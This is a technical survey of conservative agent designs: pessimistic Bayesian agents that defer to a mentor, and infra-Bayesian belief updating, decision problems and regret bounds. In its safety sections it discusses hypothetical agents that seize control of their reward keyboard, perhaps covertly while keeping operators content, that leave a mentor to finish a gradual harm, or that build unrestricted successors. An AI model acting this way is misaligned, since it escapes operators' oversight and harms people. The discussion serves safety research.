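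One choice of β protects against many events at once. In the first example, if the truth's weight stays above 0.005, then for every event E with a c_E of at least 2⁻²⁰, μ_E stays in the plausible set until E happens. There can be at most about a million such hypotheses, because each takes at least 2⁻²¹ of the prior and only half of the prior is left after the truth's share.

Many of these events will be harmless. For example, reaching step 1,000 is an unprecedented event, and any action at that step completes it. An agent pessimistic enough to include the corresponding μ_E in its plausible set must let the mentor act then.

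### What the agent may and may not do

Cohen and Hutter derive a corollary called "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do", which says that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action the mentor would never take in the same situation. This follows because the agent is probably never the first to take such an action, and the mentor never takes one. The corollary requires a program that can tell, within the time limit, whether the mentor has zero chance of taking an action. It also gives little protection if the mentor has a tiny chance of doing almost anything, as a person who sometimes presses the wrong key might.

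Another corollary is that, with at least the probability in the theorem, causing an unprecedented event E is never instrumentally useful to the agent, meaning that it never helps the agent get more reward. This is because every policy that is about to cause E has a pessimistic value of zero while μ_E is in the plausible set. Cohen and Hutter call the result fairly trivial but relevant to people who worry about what advanced agents have reason to do. The corollary covers only the incentive to cause E, and the agent may still have an incentive to prevent it.

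The agent does not turn into a copy of its mentor, even as β approaches 1. In the earlier example of the coin-flipping mentor, the agent comes to favour heads, which earns more, whatever β is. Suppose an observer starts out undecided between a fair coin and one slightly biased towards heads. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would have at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99 percent certain of the bias, by the same martingale argument. With the pessimistic agent, the observer is sure to become that certain eventually, provided the hypothesised bias is small enough.

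The precedent theorem still applies to this event, so at high β the choice that takes the observer past 99 percent will probably be one of the mentor's own coin flips. The agent chooses heads often enough to bring the observer close to the threshold, and then one of the mentor's ordinary flips takes the observer past it. Cohen and Hutter suggest that people might welcome the agent's behaviour, since the mentor wastes reward on every tails. But a gradual harm could follow the same pattern. For example, an agent might release nearly all of a pollutant and leave the mentor to release the last of it.

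### Would the agent seize control of its reward?

*Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (Cohen, 2023) argues that, under several assumptions, sufficiently advanced reinforcement learners would probably have both an incentive and the ability to interfere with how they receive reward, with catastrophic results. Cohen and Hutter describe an agent whose operator in Oxford types its rewards on a keyboard. Reward might depend on how satisfied the operators are, or on the number typed at the keyboard, whoever types it. Both hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. If the second is right, the agent could earn the most reward by taking over the keyboard, and Cohen and Hutter note that keeping control of it might require control of all existing infrastructure.

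Some illustrative values show how a pessimistic agent would treat this plan:

| | Reward depends on satisfaction | Reward depends on the keyboard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Seizing the keyboard | 0.1 | 1 |

If the two hypotheses are equally likely, an expected-utility agent has a reason to experiment. It could seize the keyboard briefly, see what reward followed, and then either keep the keyboard or go back to work. If the test lost almost no reward and the operators let the agent return to work, this plan would be worth about 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, compared with 0.8 for continuing to work. A pessimistic agent with both hypotheses in its plausible set would keep working, because under the satisfaction hypothesis the test only loses reward, which makes the plan worth slightly less than 0.8.

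This argument requires much less pessimism than the theorem does. If the satisfaction hypothesis has a weight of 0.05, a β of 0.95 is enough to keep it in the plausible set or at its edge.

Cohen and Hutter describe the argument that a Bayesian agent would seize its reward as worrying and the argument that a pessimistic agent would not as reassuring, but they say both are informal and do not claim to have settled the matter. In the spirit of pessimism, they recommend taking the worrying argument more seriously and demanding more rigour from the reassuring one.

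One weakness of the reassuring argument is that it assumes the operators would dislike the takeover. An agent that secretly controlled the keyboard and kept the operators content might earn a high reward under both hypotheses. To rule this out, the plausible set would need another hypothesis under which secret control ends badly. The μ_E for that event is such a hypothesis, but keeping it in the set could again require a β extremely close to 1.

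### Events that the hypotheses miss

The proof uses realizability twice. First, μ_E is a copy of the true environment, so the agent's hypotheses must include both μ_E and the true environment. Second, the martingale calculation works only for the hypothesis that gives the true probabilities. If that hypothesis is missing, even the best available one could lose almost all its weight to other hypotheses, and a copy of it with a bad ending would lose weight in proportion.

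Cohen and Hutter point out that the theorem does not require a set of hypotheses based on time and memory limits. Any set works if it contains the truth and, for each hypothesis in it and each event of concern, a copy that ends badly. Designers could write a short list of world-models by hand and add the copies themselves. But they could add copies only for events they had thought of, so they would lose the theorem's main attraction, which is that it covers events nobody foresaw.

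Even a large set of hypotheses leaves out events that take too long to recognise. It may be easy to check whether the agent has opened a valve, but checking whether opening it will lead to a catastrophe may require simulating the world far into the future. A world-model only has to produce the next observation. If the check exceeds the limit, the set may not contain μ_E, in which case the theorem gives no guarantee. Raising the limit brings in more events but makes the agent even harder to run.

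### Delayed harm

The theorem covers an event only at the moment an action completes it. Suppose the agent opens a valve and a reservoir runs dry 1,000 steps later, and let E be the event that someone acts while the reservoir is dry. Opening the valve does not complete E. Under μ_E, the zero rewards begin only after 1,000 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards from then on make up at most 0.00004 of the value, so the agent has almost no reason to keep the valve closed.

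Once the reservoir is dry, every action completes E. If μ_E is in the plausible set, all pessimistic values are zero, so the agent defers and the mentor formally causes E. This satisfies the theorem even though the agent emptied the reservoir.

Choosing a different event avoids this problem. Opening a valve that will probably drain the reservoir is itself an event, and it happens immediately. Cohen and Hutter have this kind of event in mind when they let E be the set of histories that cause some catastrophe, and they stress that the theorem holds even if nobody can recognise the catastrophe at the time. The agent's protection then depends on how hard the harm is to predict. A program must be able to predict it within the limit, and if that program is long, c_E will be small and β will have to be higher.

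### Harm that the mentor causes

Some other safety schemes have a person watch the agent and step in before it does something dangerous. Cohen and Hutter object that the person may not recognise a series of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never carry out such a series by accident themselves. Under Cohen and Hutter's own theorem, the mentor only has to avoid causing the disaster.

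The protection against an event E ends if the mentor causes E, because E then has a precedent. Suppose E is a car crash and the mentor crashes once while driving. The hypothesis μ_E predicts that every reward after the crash will be zero. When the agent then receives a positive reward, the weight of μ_E falls to zero and never recovers.

The second crash is still unprecedented, and the theorem covers it separately if the agent can count crashes within the time limit. The constant for the second crash will usually be somewhat smaller than c_E because the event's description also has to include the number two. The agent can therefore keep some of its caution after one accident, but the protection weakens as the mentor has more accidents.

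### A guarantee without the truth's weight

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, criticise the 2020 bound for depending on the complexity of the environment. They remove this dependence with an agent that maximises expected value instead of worst-case value. Its prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number, although real rewards always lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from anything new and believes it could lose a great deal. If the highest expected value it can find is −1 or lower, it lets a mentor act.

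Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, for some constant C, an agent with

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

never causes E before one of its mentors does. This holds with certainty, where the 2020 theorem allowed a small chance of failure.

The weight of the truth drops out because the agent averages over all its hypotheses. In the 2020 design, μ_E needs enough weight of its own to get into the plausible set. In the new design, every hypothesis that fits the past has copies in which E leads to a reward of −L forever. Whichever hypotheses the agent currently favours, these copies together hold at least a fixed share of its belief once E has happened. If that share is 2⁻²⁰ and L is 2²¹, or about two million, then the expected value after E is at most

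1 − (2²¹ + 1) × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ −1

This is just low enough to call in a mentor. The agent can foresee the drop, so it does not choose an action that would complete E.

The bound also covers repeated events. The agent can cause the nth occurrence of E only if

n · (log₂(n + 1))² > L · 2^(−K(E) − C)

If L is 1,000 times the minimum needed for the first occurrence, the agent cannot cause any of the first 36 occurrences. A mentor would have to cause all 36 before the agent could cause one.

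The weight on the truth, w(μ), still affects how much help the agent needs. The agent calls in a mentor when its expected value is low enough, and the expected number of steps at which this happens is at most L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w(μ)). If L is 2²¹, the discount factor γ is 0.99 and w(μ) is 0.5, the bound is about 145 million steps, although the actual number could be much lower.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their guarantee relies on the mentors never causing a bad event. This may be hard to ensure, since a mentor can take over in a situation that other policies created and the mentor would have avoided. The agent might also build a successor without the same restrictions. A mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

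### Computing the safe action

Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations of their intractable agent would preserve its safety, but an approximation could easily lose it. In the worked example, μ_E starts with a weight of about 5 × 10⁻⁷ and makes the same predictions as the truth until E happens. A program that saved time by discarding unlikely or redundant hypotheses would probably discard μ_E early. The agent's predictions would remain just as accurate, so ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal the lost protection.

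Ebtekar and Cohen's agent is not computable. They note that the 2020 paper shows how to restrict the prior so that it protects only against events that a program can recognise quickly, but the resulting algorithm is still very slow. They see more hope in neural networks, which may succeed because they approximate the theory's ideal Bayesian predictor well. If so, developers might be able to build a similar agent with existing machine-learning methods. Ebtekar and Cohen say experiments are needed to find out whether such an agent could be both safe enough and capable enough for real tasks.

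## How does an infra-Bayesian agent represent and update its beliefs?

Cohen and Hutter's precedent theorem gives no guarantee if the true environment is missing from the agent's hypotheses. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alex Appel introduced in 2020, starts from the view that a real-world agent's hypotheses will never include the true environment. Kosoy and Appel therefore give the agent hypotheses that describe only some features of the world, and the agent assumes the worst about everything else.

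### Why the truth is out of reach

In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Kosoy gave two reasons why an agent cannot hold a perfect model of a world that contains it. First, the model would have to predict the agent's own behaviour, but the agent could consult the prediction and then do the opposite. Second, an agent that works with many hypotheses needs more computing power than any one of them, so the agent is too complex to appear inside its own hypotheses. The same difficulty arises if the world contains other agents as complex as this one.

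A Bayesian agent can become certain of something false if its prior gives the truth no probability. Suppose the world consists of two bits, and the agent gives some probability to 00, 01 and 10 but none to 11. If the truth is 11 and the agent sees that the first bit is 1, it updates by Bayes' rule and becomes certain that the second bit is 0.

Adding hypotheses does not remove the problem, because for any prior there is a sequence of bits that the agent cannot learn to predict. Each bit is whichever value the agent considers less likely given the earlier bits, or 0 if it considers both equally likely. However long the agent watches this sequence, it never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half. Anyone who could compute the agent's predictions could produce such a sequence. Kosoy calls Bayesian agents dogmatic because they are certain that the world is simple enough for one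 of their hypotheses to describe it.

### Hypotheses about part of the world

Kosoy illustrates the alternative with an infinite sequence of bits. An agent might suspect that every even-numbered bit is 0 and have no idea about the odd-numbered ones. Its hypothesis is then the set of all probability distributions under which the even bits are certain to be 0. The odd bits can follow any pattern, including one that no computer could generate. This is a credal set, like the one for Ellsberg's urn.

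A Bayesian could average over the set, but the result would be a single distribution with definite predictions about the odd bits. If that distribution gave each odd bit an independent probability of one half, the agent would be almost certain that about half of the next million odd bits will be 0, even though nothing it knows supports that prediction.

The difference affects what the agent does. Suppose that before each bit the agent may bet that the bit will be 0. A winning bet pays 1, a losing bet pays nothing, and declining to bet pays 0.4. The infra-Bayesian agent bets on the even bits, where its worst expected payoff is 1, and declines on the odd bits, where a bet might always lose. The Bayesian who gives each odd bit a one-half probability of being 0 bets on those too, because the expected payoff is 0.5. If every odd bit is 1, the Bayesian earns nothing on them.

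An infra-Bayesian agent usually has a prior over many such sets, some more precise than others. It might also consider a hypothesis under which most of the odd bits are 0. Appel suggests that such an agent would bet on odd bits occasionally and stop if it kept losing. This policy does well if the odd bits are predictable and loses little otherwise.

### Measures with offsets

Credal sets are enough for an agent that chooses its whole policy in advance and then follows it. Kosoy and Appel found that they are not enough for an agent that updates its beliefs as it goes along, so they added two numbers to each distribution. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give a simplified version of the definition that a computer can work with. The basic object is an affine measure, or a-measure, which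 is a pair

(λμ, b)

where μ is a probability distribution over possible histories, λ is a scale factor of at least 0, and b is an offset of at least 0. If f gives each history a return between 0 and 1, the value of the a-measure is

λ · E_μ[f] + b

The scale λ controls how much the predictions of μ matter. The offset b is an amount that the agent's remaining choices cannot change.

An infradistribution Ψ is a set of a-measures. Its value is the lowest that any member gives:

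E_Ψ[f] = the minimum over (λμ, b) in Ψ of (λ · E_μ[f] + b)

If every λ is 1 and every b is 0, this is the ordinary worst case over a set of distributions. Other values let a distribution count only partly. For example, a plan worth 0.6 under distribution A and 0.1 under distribution B has an ordinary worst-case value of 0.1. If the set instead contains (A, 0) and (0.5B, 0.5), the plan is worth 0.6 under the first and 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.55 under the second, so its value is 0.55. Even if the plan were worth 0 under B, its value would be 0.5.

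Kosoy and Appel impose several conditions on the set. It must be closed and convex, a return of 0 in every history must have the value 0, and a return of 1 in every history must have the value 1. They also add everything that could never change a minimum, so that two sets that always give the same values become identical. This step requires a wider class of measures, in which some histories can have negative weight if the offset is large enough to compensate.

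They then prove that each infradistribution corresponds to exactly one way of assigning values to return functions. The value must never fall when returns rise, must have no sudden jumps, and must be concave. Concavity means that a half-and-half mixture of two return functions is worth at least the average of their separate values. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom of uncertainty aversion similarly implies that hedging never makes an agent worse off. Ordinary probability is the special case in which the mixture is worth exactly the average, so hedging brings no gain.

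### Averaging or taking the minimum

An infra-Bayesian agent can combine two infradistributions in two ways. A probabilistic mixture averages their worst cases, like the earlier rule for an agent with a prior over several plausible sets. The agent forms it by taking every possible selection of one a-measure from each infradistribution and averaging each selection with the prior weights. A Knightian mixture pools the a-measures into one set without weights, so its value is the lower of the two worst cases.

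The choice between them can determine how the agent behaves. Suppose an agent thinks a meteor might destroy its town today. Under the normal hypothesis, going to work is worth 0.8 and spending the day saying farewell is worth 0.3. Under the meteor hypothesis, work is worth 0 in the worst case and farewells are worth 0.1.

| | Normal | Meteor | Probabilistic mixture (0.95 and 0.05) | Knightian mixture |
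|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to work | 0.8 | 0 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Say farewell | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.1 |

The agent goes to work under the probabilistic mixture and says farewell under the Knightian mixture. If the meteor hypothesis gave every action a value of 0, it would add nothing to any action's value in the probabilistic mixture, so the agent would ignore it. In the Knightian mixture, it would make every action worth 0, leaving the agent no basis for choosing.

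Kosoy answers the complaint that a worst-case agent must constantly fear a stroke or a meteor by arguing that each hypothesis can limit the probability of a disaster. The agent averages over hypotheses and assumes the worst only within each one, about matters on which that hypothesis makes no prediction. This answer depends on which uncertainties the designer treats as Knightian. If the risk of a meteor were one of them, the agent would still constantly fear it.

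### Updating on evidence

Suppose an agent has Knightian uncertainty between two models, A and B. It then makes an observation that had a probability of 50 percent under A and 1 percent under B. Under both models, the agent would have expected to earn 0.8 if it had observed something else. It must now choose between action 1, worth 0.7 under A and 0.2 under B, and action 2, worth 0.3 under A and 0.4 under B.

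The agent can update by applying Bayes' rule to each model separately and keeping both in the set. The worst-case values are then 0.2 for action 1 and 0.3 for action 2, so the agent takes action 2. This method ignores that A predicted the evidence 50 times better than B did.

Multiplying each model's values by the probability that the model gave to the evidence would make this problem worse. An action worth x under both models would score 0.5x under A and 0.01x under B, so B, which predicted the evidence badly, would always supply the minimum and determine the decision.

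Scaling fails because it removes most of what B contributed to the original plan. Under B, the agent had a 99 percent chance of observing something else and earning 0.8, which contributed 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792 to the plan's value. Under A, the corresponding contribution was 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Kosoy and Appel keep these amounts as offsets, so an action worth x scores 0.5x + 0.4 under A and 0.01x + 0.792 under B. A gives the lower score whenever x is below 0.8.

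| | Action 1 under A | Action 1 under B | Action 2 under A | Action 2 under B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Bayesian updates | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Action 2 |
| Scaling alone | 0.35 | 0.002 | 0.15 | 0.004 | Action 2 |
| Scaling with offsets | 0.75 | 0.794 | 0.55 | 0.796 | Action 1 |

To write the rule in general, let L be 1 for histories that fit the evidence and 0 for all others. The update changes each a-measure as follows:

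(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λ · E_μ[(1 − L) · f])

Here μL is the part of μ that remains after the agent removes the histories that the evidence rules out. The offset grows by the return that μ assigned to those histories.

The agent then rescales the set so that its values again run from 0 to 1. In the example, a return of 0 from now on would be worth 0.4, the smaller of the two offsets. A return of 1 would be worth 0.9 under A and 0.802 under B, so its value is the smaller number, 0.802. The agent subtracts 0.4 from every value and divides by the difference, 0.402. This gives action 1 a value of about 0.87 and action 2 a value of about 0.37, without changing their order. The division is impossible when returns of 0 and 1 have the same value, which happens when nothing the agent does from then on can affect its worst case. Bayes' rule is likewise undefined after an event of probability zero.

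If A were the only model, the agent would subtract 0.4 and divide by 0.5, which matches Bayes' rule exactly. Aryal and colleagues confirmed this agreement in simple bandit tests. They also note that the update never creates new corners in the set, so a program can store a finite list of corner points and update only those, not the infinitely many a-measures between them.

### Why the agent keeps to its plan

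The offsets make the agent dynamically consistent, which means that after any observation it still prefers the actions that its best initial plan recommended. This follows from splitting the expected return into two parts:

E_μ[f] = E_μ[L · f] + E_μ[(1 − L) · f]

The update moves the last term into the offset and leaves the total unchanged. In the example, the agent would have computed the same values, 0.75 and 0.55, before the evidence arrived.

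Updating each model separately also goes wrong for a reason other than scaling. Kosoy and Appel give an example with a fair coin, in which the evidence is equally likely under both models. The agent sees the coin and then calls out "heads" or "tails". Under the first model, it earns 1 if its call matches the coin and 0 otherwise. Under the second, after heads it earns 1 for calling "tails" and 0 for calling "heads", and after tails it earns 0.5 whatever it calls.

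Always calling "tails" earns an average of 0.5 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second. Matching the coin earns 1 and 0.25. Always calling "tails" is therefore the better maximin plan. But if the coin lands heads and the agent updates each environment separately, both calls have a worst case of 0, and the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. With offsets, it remembers that the tails branch was worth 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. The worst-case value is then 0.25 for calling "heads" and 0.5 for calling "tails".

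It is debatable whether the agent should care about a branch it knows did not happen. Suppose that in the second environment, calling "heads" after heads earns 0.1 instead of 0. An agent that looked only at its present situation would call "heads", which is now certain to earn at least 0.1. The infra-Bayesian agent still calls "tails", which might earn nothing, because "tails" gives the better worst case across both branches. Kosoy replies that one could equally ask why a Bayesian's present beliefs should follow from its past ones. She also notes that researchers state guarantees for a learning agent from the standpoint of its prior, so an agent designed to meet them should stay consistent with that standpoint.

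Dynamic consistency makes the agent's beliefs depend on its goals. A Bayesian can update without a utility function, but an infra-Bayesian agent needs one to calculate the offsets. In the example with models A and B, suppose the agent had expected a utility of only 0.1, instead of 0.8, if the evidence had been different. The offsets become 0.05 and 0.099. Action 1 now has a worst value of 0.101 and action 2 has a worst value of 0.103, both under B, so the agent switches to action 2 even though the evidence and the two models' predictions are unchanged. The choice now depends on B because the agent's overall prospects are much worse under B than under A, even though the evidence was very unlikely under B.

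After seeing the evidence, an agent that had instead given A and B equal weights in a probabilistic mixture would count the value under A 50 times as much as the value under B, as a Bayesian would.

### Newcomb's problem and the Nirvana trick

Other agents may act on predictions of what an agent will do. Newcomb's problem is the standard example. In the version that Aryal and colleagues use, a transparent box holds $1 and an opaque box holds either $10 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts $10 in the opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box.

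| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 10 | 0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | 11 | 1 |

Taking both boxes pays $1 more in each column. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, therefore recommends taking both. But if the predictor is always right, agents that take one box leave with $10 and agents that take both leave with $1. Evidential decision theory recommends one box, because it treats the choice as evidence about what the predictor did.

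The problem does not fit the usual idea of an environment, which responds to the agent's actions and not to its policy. Kosoy and Appel replace the predictor with a set of ordinary environments, one for each policy the predictor might have expected. Here there are two, matching the columns of the table, and the agent has Knightian uncertainty about which one it is in.

Maximin alone gives the wrong answer. The worst result is 0 for taking one box and 1 for taking both, so the agent takes both. These environments include cases that cannot occur, since a perfect predictor never expects one box from an agent that takes two. Kosoy and Appel remove such cases with what they call the Nirvana trick. Whenever the agent departs from the policy that an environment assumes, its reward becomes infinite:

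| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes | Worst value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 10 | ∞ | 10 |
| Agent takes both boxes | ∞ | 1 | 1 |

A minimum is never infinite if a finite value is available, so the agent ignores the mispredicted cases. It compares 10 with 1 and takes one box.

The agent never expects to receive the infinite reward. The trick depends on the worst-case rule, because an agent that averaged over the two columns would assign every row an infinite value. It also requires deterministic policies. An agent that randomized its choices internally would have some chance of departing from any fixed prediction, so every such policy would have an infinite value. Kosoy and Appel handle random choice by treating a coin or random number generator as a part of the environment that the agent can decide to use.

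A best-case agent would also take one box if mispredictions had a utility of minus infinity, so Newcomb's problem by itself gives no reason to prefer worst-case reasoning. Kosoy prefers it because it guarantees the agent a minimum utility whenever the true environment fits the hypothesis, while best-case reasoning gives no comparable guarantee.

Kosoy and Appel first used the Nirvana trick for convenience, though its infinite reward fits awkwardly into a theory where returns lie between 0 and 1. Appel later came to see the trick as a consequence of the mathematics. The most natural way to translate a policy-dependent problem into ordinary environments produces a list of assumed policies, with Nirvana for any departure from them.

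*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* avoids the infinite reward by treating a misprediction as a logical contradiction. It is part of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a newer series of posts by Brittany Gelb that Kosoy and Appel now recommend to newcomers instead of their own original posts. This version removes the probability of the contradictory case, so the remaining probabilities sum to less than 1. The agent minimises its largest expected loss, and the missing probability adds no loss. A mispredicted case therefore counts as the best possible outcome, and it cannot be the worst case unless every alternative is just as good.

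Real predictors make mistakes. If the predictor is right with probability α whatever the agent does, taking one box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 11(1 − α) + α. These are equal at α = 0.55. At α = 0.9, taking one box earns 9 and taking both earns 2. Aryal and colleagues built an agent that correctly switched policies at the 0.55 threshold. But they gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. The test shows that their program evaluates policies correctly, but it gives little evidence about how an agent would discover that someone was predicting it.

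### Agreement with updateless decision theory

Under updateless decision theory, an agent chooses the policy that looks best before it has observed anything, then follows that policy whatever it sees. Infra-Bayesian agents do update, but the offsets tend to lead them to the same choices. This is easiest to see in counterfactual mugging, a problem where both causal and evidential decision theory do badly.

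A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that pays earns 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 on average, and an agent that refuses earns nothing. But after the coin lands heads, paying only loses $100, so an agent that follows causal or evidential decision theory refuses.

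The infra-Bayesian agent pays after heads because paying has the higher value. It considers one environment in which the predictor expects it to pay and another in which the predictor expects it to refuse. After heads, the first has an offset of $5,000, from the half chance of winning $10,000 on tails, and the second has an offset of $0. If the agent pays, only the first environment is free of contradiction, and the value is $5,000 − $50 = $4,950. If it refuses, only the second is, and the value is $0.

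*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* finds that an infra-Bayesian agent refuses to pay in the XOR blackmail problem, as a causal decision theorist would. In this problem, a house has a 1 percent chance of a termite infestation that would cost $1 million. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict whether the owner will pay. The blackmailer sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner will not pay. Evidential decision theory recommends paying, since paying is evidence that the house is sound. But an owner who pays loses 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990 on average, and one who refuses loses $10,000.

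Kosoy said on the AXRP podcast that nobody had given updateless decision theory a full mathematical definition before infra-Bayesianism, which she said solves at least a very large class of the relevant decision problems. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* makes a more limited claim, describing infra-Bayesianism as an approximation to functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory, with the advantage that a learning agent could run it as code.

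### Predictions that the agent never gets to test

The approximation fails in some problems where the agent cannot expose a wrong prediction. In one version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. One holds $1,000, and the predictor puts $1 million in the other only if it expects the agent to take just that box on seeing it full. The best policy is to take only the million-dollar box when it is full, because an agent with that policy always finds the million.

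In one environment, the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes if the large one is full, so the large box is empty. An agent that would take only the large box if it were full never sees it full, so its behavior never contradicts the prediction. The agent must therefore include this environment when it computes its worst case, and it can get at most $1,000 there. Every policy thus has a worst-case value of $1,000 or less, and any policy that takes both boxes when the large one is empty reaches $1,000, whatever it would do if the large one were full. The infra-Bayesian agent has no reason to adopt the policy that would earn the million.

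This problem lacks a property called pseudocausality. Roughly, a problem lacks it if some inferior policy differs from the best one only in situations that never arise under the inferior policy. One such policy here is to take both boxes when the large one is full. It differs from the best policy only when the agent sees a full box, and an agent following it never sees one. Newcomb's original problem, counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail all have the property.

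A little noise can restore the right answer if the problem repeats. Suppose a predictor who expects the agent to take both boxes still fills the large box by mistake 1 percent of the time. In a single round, the agent has a 99 percent chance of finding the box empty, which leaves it unable to prove the prediction wrong. Over 500 rounds, the chance that it never sees a full box is only about 0.7 percent. Once it sees one, taking only that box contradicts the prediction, which removes from consideration the case where the predictor expects it to take both. With enough rounds, the agent comes to prefer taking only the large box when it is full.

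## What can be guaranteed when the truth is outside the agent's hypotheses?

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis, such as the earlier one that every even-numbered bit is 0, is true if the real environment is one of those it allows. An agent that knows the hypothesis is true can guarantee itself at least the highest worst-case reward that any policy can achieve over those environments. Infra-Bayesian guarantees give conditions under which an agent can learn to get this much reward without knowing in advance which of its hypotheses is true.

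In Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, a later episode of the AXRP podcast, Kosoy explains why a Bayesian agent has no such guarantee. If the odd bits behave in a way that none of its hypotheses describes, the agent can also fail to learn about the even bits. Suppose each even bit is really 0 with probability 0.9, every odd bit is 1, and the agent has two hypotheses:

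| | Chance that an even bit is 0 | Chance that an odd bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 |

A is right about the even bits. When an even bit is 0 and the next bit is 1, both hypotheses give the pair probability 0.45. When both bits are 1, A gives the pair 0.05 and B gives it 0.45, so the odds shift ninefold towards B. This happens about ten times in a hundred pairs, which favours B by a factor of about 3.5 billion. The agent becomes almost certain that the even bits are coin flips. Two imprecise hypotheses with the same probabilities for the even bits and no constraints on the odd ones would avoid this error.

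### Learning an imprecise hypothesis

A class of imprecise hypotheses is learnable if a single policy can do nearly as well as each hypothesis promises, provided the agent is patient enough. Let π_γ be the agent's policy when its discount factor is γ. For every hypothesis H in the class, as γ approaches 1,

[maximum over π of minimum over h in H of V(π, h)] − [minimum over h in H of V(π_γ, h)] → 0

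In the earlier betting game, one hypothesis is that the even bits are 0. Under it, the agent can guarantee an average of 0.7 by betting on each even bit, where it wins 1, and declining on each odd bit, where it gets 0.4. A second hypothesis might add that each odd bit has at least a 0.6 chance of being 0, whatever came before, which raises the guaranteed average to 0.8. If both hypotheses are true, the learning agent eventually averages at least about 0.8. If every odd bit is 1, only the first is true, and the agent eventually averages at least about 0.7.

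The agent still needs an informative hypothesis that is true. A hypothesis that allows every possible sequence is always true, but it guarantees only 0.4, the payoff for declining every bet. Infra-Bayesianism therefore weakens the realizability assumption but does not remove it.

### Bounds for repeated choices

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) proved how fast an agent can learn in a simple setting called a bandit problem. In each round, the agent chooses an option, called an arm, and sees an outcome. In the standard version, each arm has a fixed, unknown distribution of outcomes. Kosoy instead gives each arm a fixed, unknown credal set. In every round, an adversary can choose any distribution from the chosen arm's set and can base this choice on everything that has happened so far.

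One of her examples is a city that sets its traffic lights each day. Residents make a steady average number of leisure trips, but their choice between the beach and the cinema is unpredictable. Suppose drivers wait 10 seconds on the beach road and 30 on the cinema road. If everyone goes to the cinema, the average wait is 30 seconds. If the city can make both waits 20 seconds, the average is 20 whatever the residents choose, so this setting has the better worst case. The city also has to learn the total number of trips, which it does not know at first, because that number affects how it should treat drivers on a third road that crosses the other two.

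Regret after N rounds is N times the best worst-case reward per round, minus the lowest expected total that the agent could get from any adversary the true hypothesis allows. Kosoy bounds it under four assumptions:

- Each credal set depends only on the average outcome.
- The conditions on that average are linear equations.
- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and does not change too sharply with it.
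- The hypotheses are points in a space with finitely many dimensions, and the equations depend linearly on the point.

The second assumption excludes some natural hypotheses, such as the inequality "this arm's average reward is at least 0.7". Kosoy found that simple bandits with hypotheses of this form often have poor regret bounds.

Her algorithm keeps every hypothesis that fits the evidence and selects the one that promises the most. It plays that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome is informative enough to rule out a substantial part of the remaining set, then selects again. The agent is therefore optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about what happens within it. If the promise was too good, the agent finds out by testing it. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the regret grows no faster than

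(R/S) · D_Z² · D_W^(5/6) · √N

plus a term that does not grow with N.

| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | number of rounds |
| D_Z | number of dimensions in the space of hypotheses |
| D_W | number of independent equations that a hypothesis imposes on the average outcome |
| R | roughly, how unevenly the equations respond to different changes in the outcome |
| S | sine of the smallest angle at which a credal set meets the boundary of the possible outcomes |

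With 100 times as many rounds, the bound on total regret is 10 times larger, so the bound on average regret per round is 10 times smaller. A small S makes learning harder because a credal set that meets the boundary at a shallow angle can change a lot when the hypothesis changes slightly. The bound does not depend on the number of arms, which can be infinite, because the agent only plays arms that are best under some hypothesis.

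Kosoy also gives a bound that grows only logarithmically in N when the class has a positive gap. A positive gap means that whenever an over-optimistic hypothesis recommends an inferior arm, its predictions for that arm differ from those of the true hypothesis by at least a fixed amount. Playing the arm therefore exposes the error quickly.

### A general theory of regret

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the theory to any class in which each hypothesis assigns each decision a convex set of distributions over observations. A decision can be a whole policy for a multi-step episode, so the theory covers episodic reinforcement learning as well as bandits.

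Their algorithm estimates what each decision would lead to, then chooses decisions at random in a way that either earns a good reward or reveals an error in the estimate. A quantity they call the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient, dec(ε), measures how hard this is. Roughly, it is the regret the agent must accept because some hypotheses promise more than the estimate does, yet predict almost the same observations for the decisions it is making. Here ε sets how close the predictions have to be. The bound is

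regret ≤ 2N · dec(ε) + α + 2Nδ, where ε = √(β/N)

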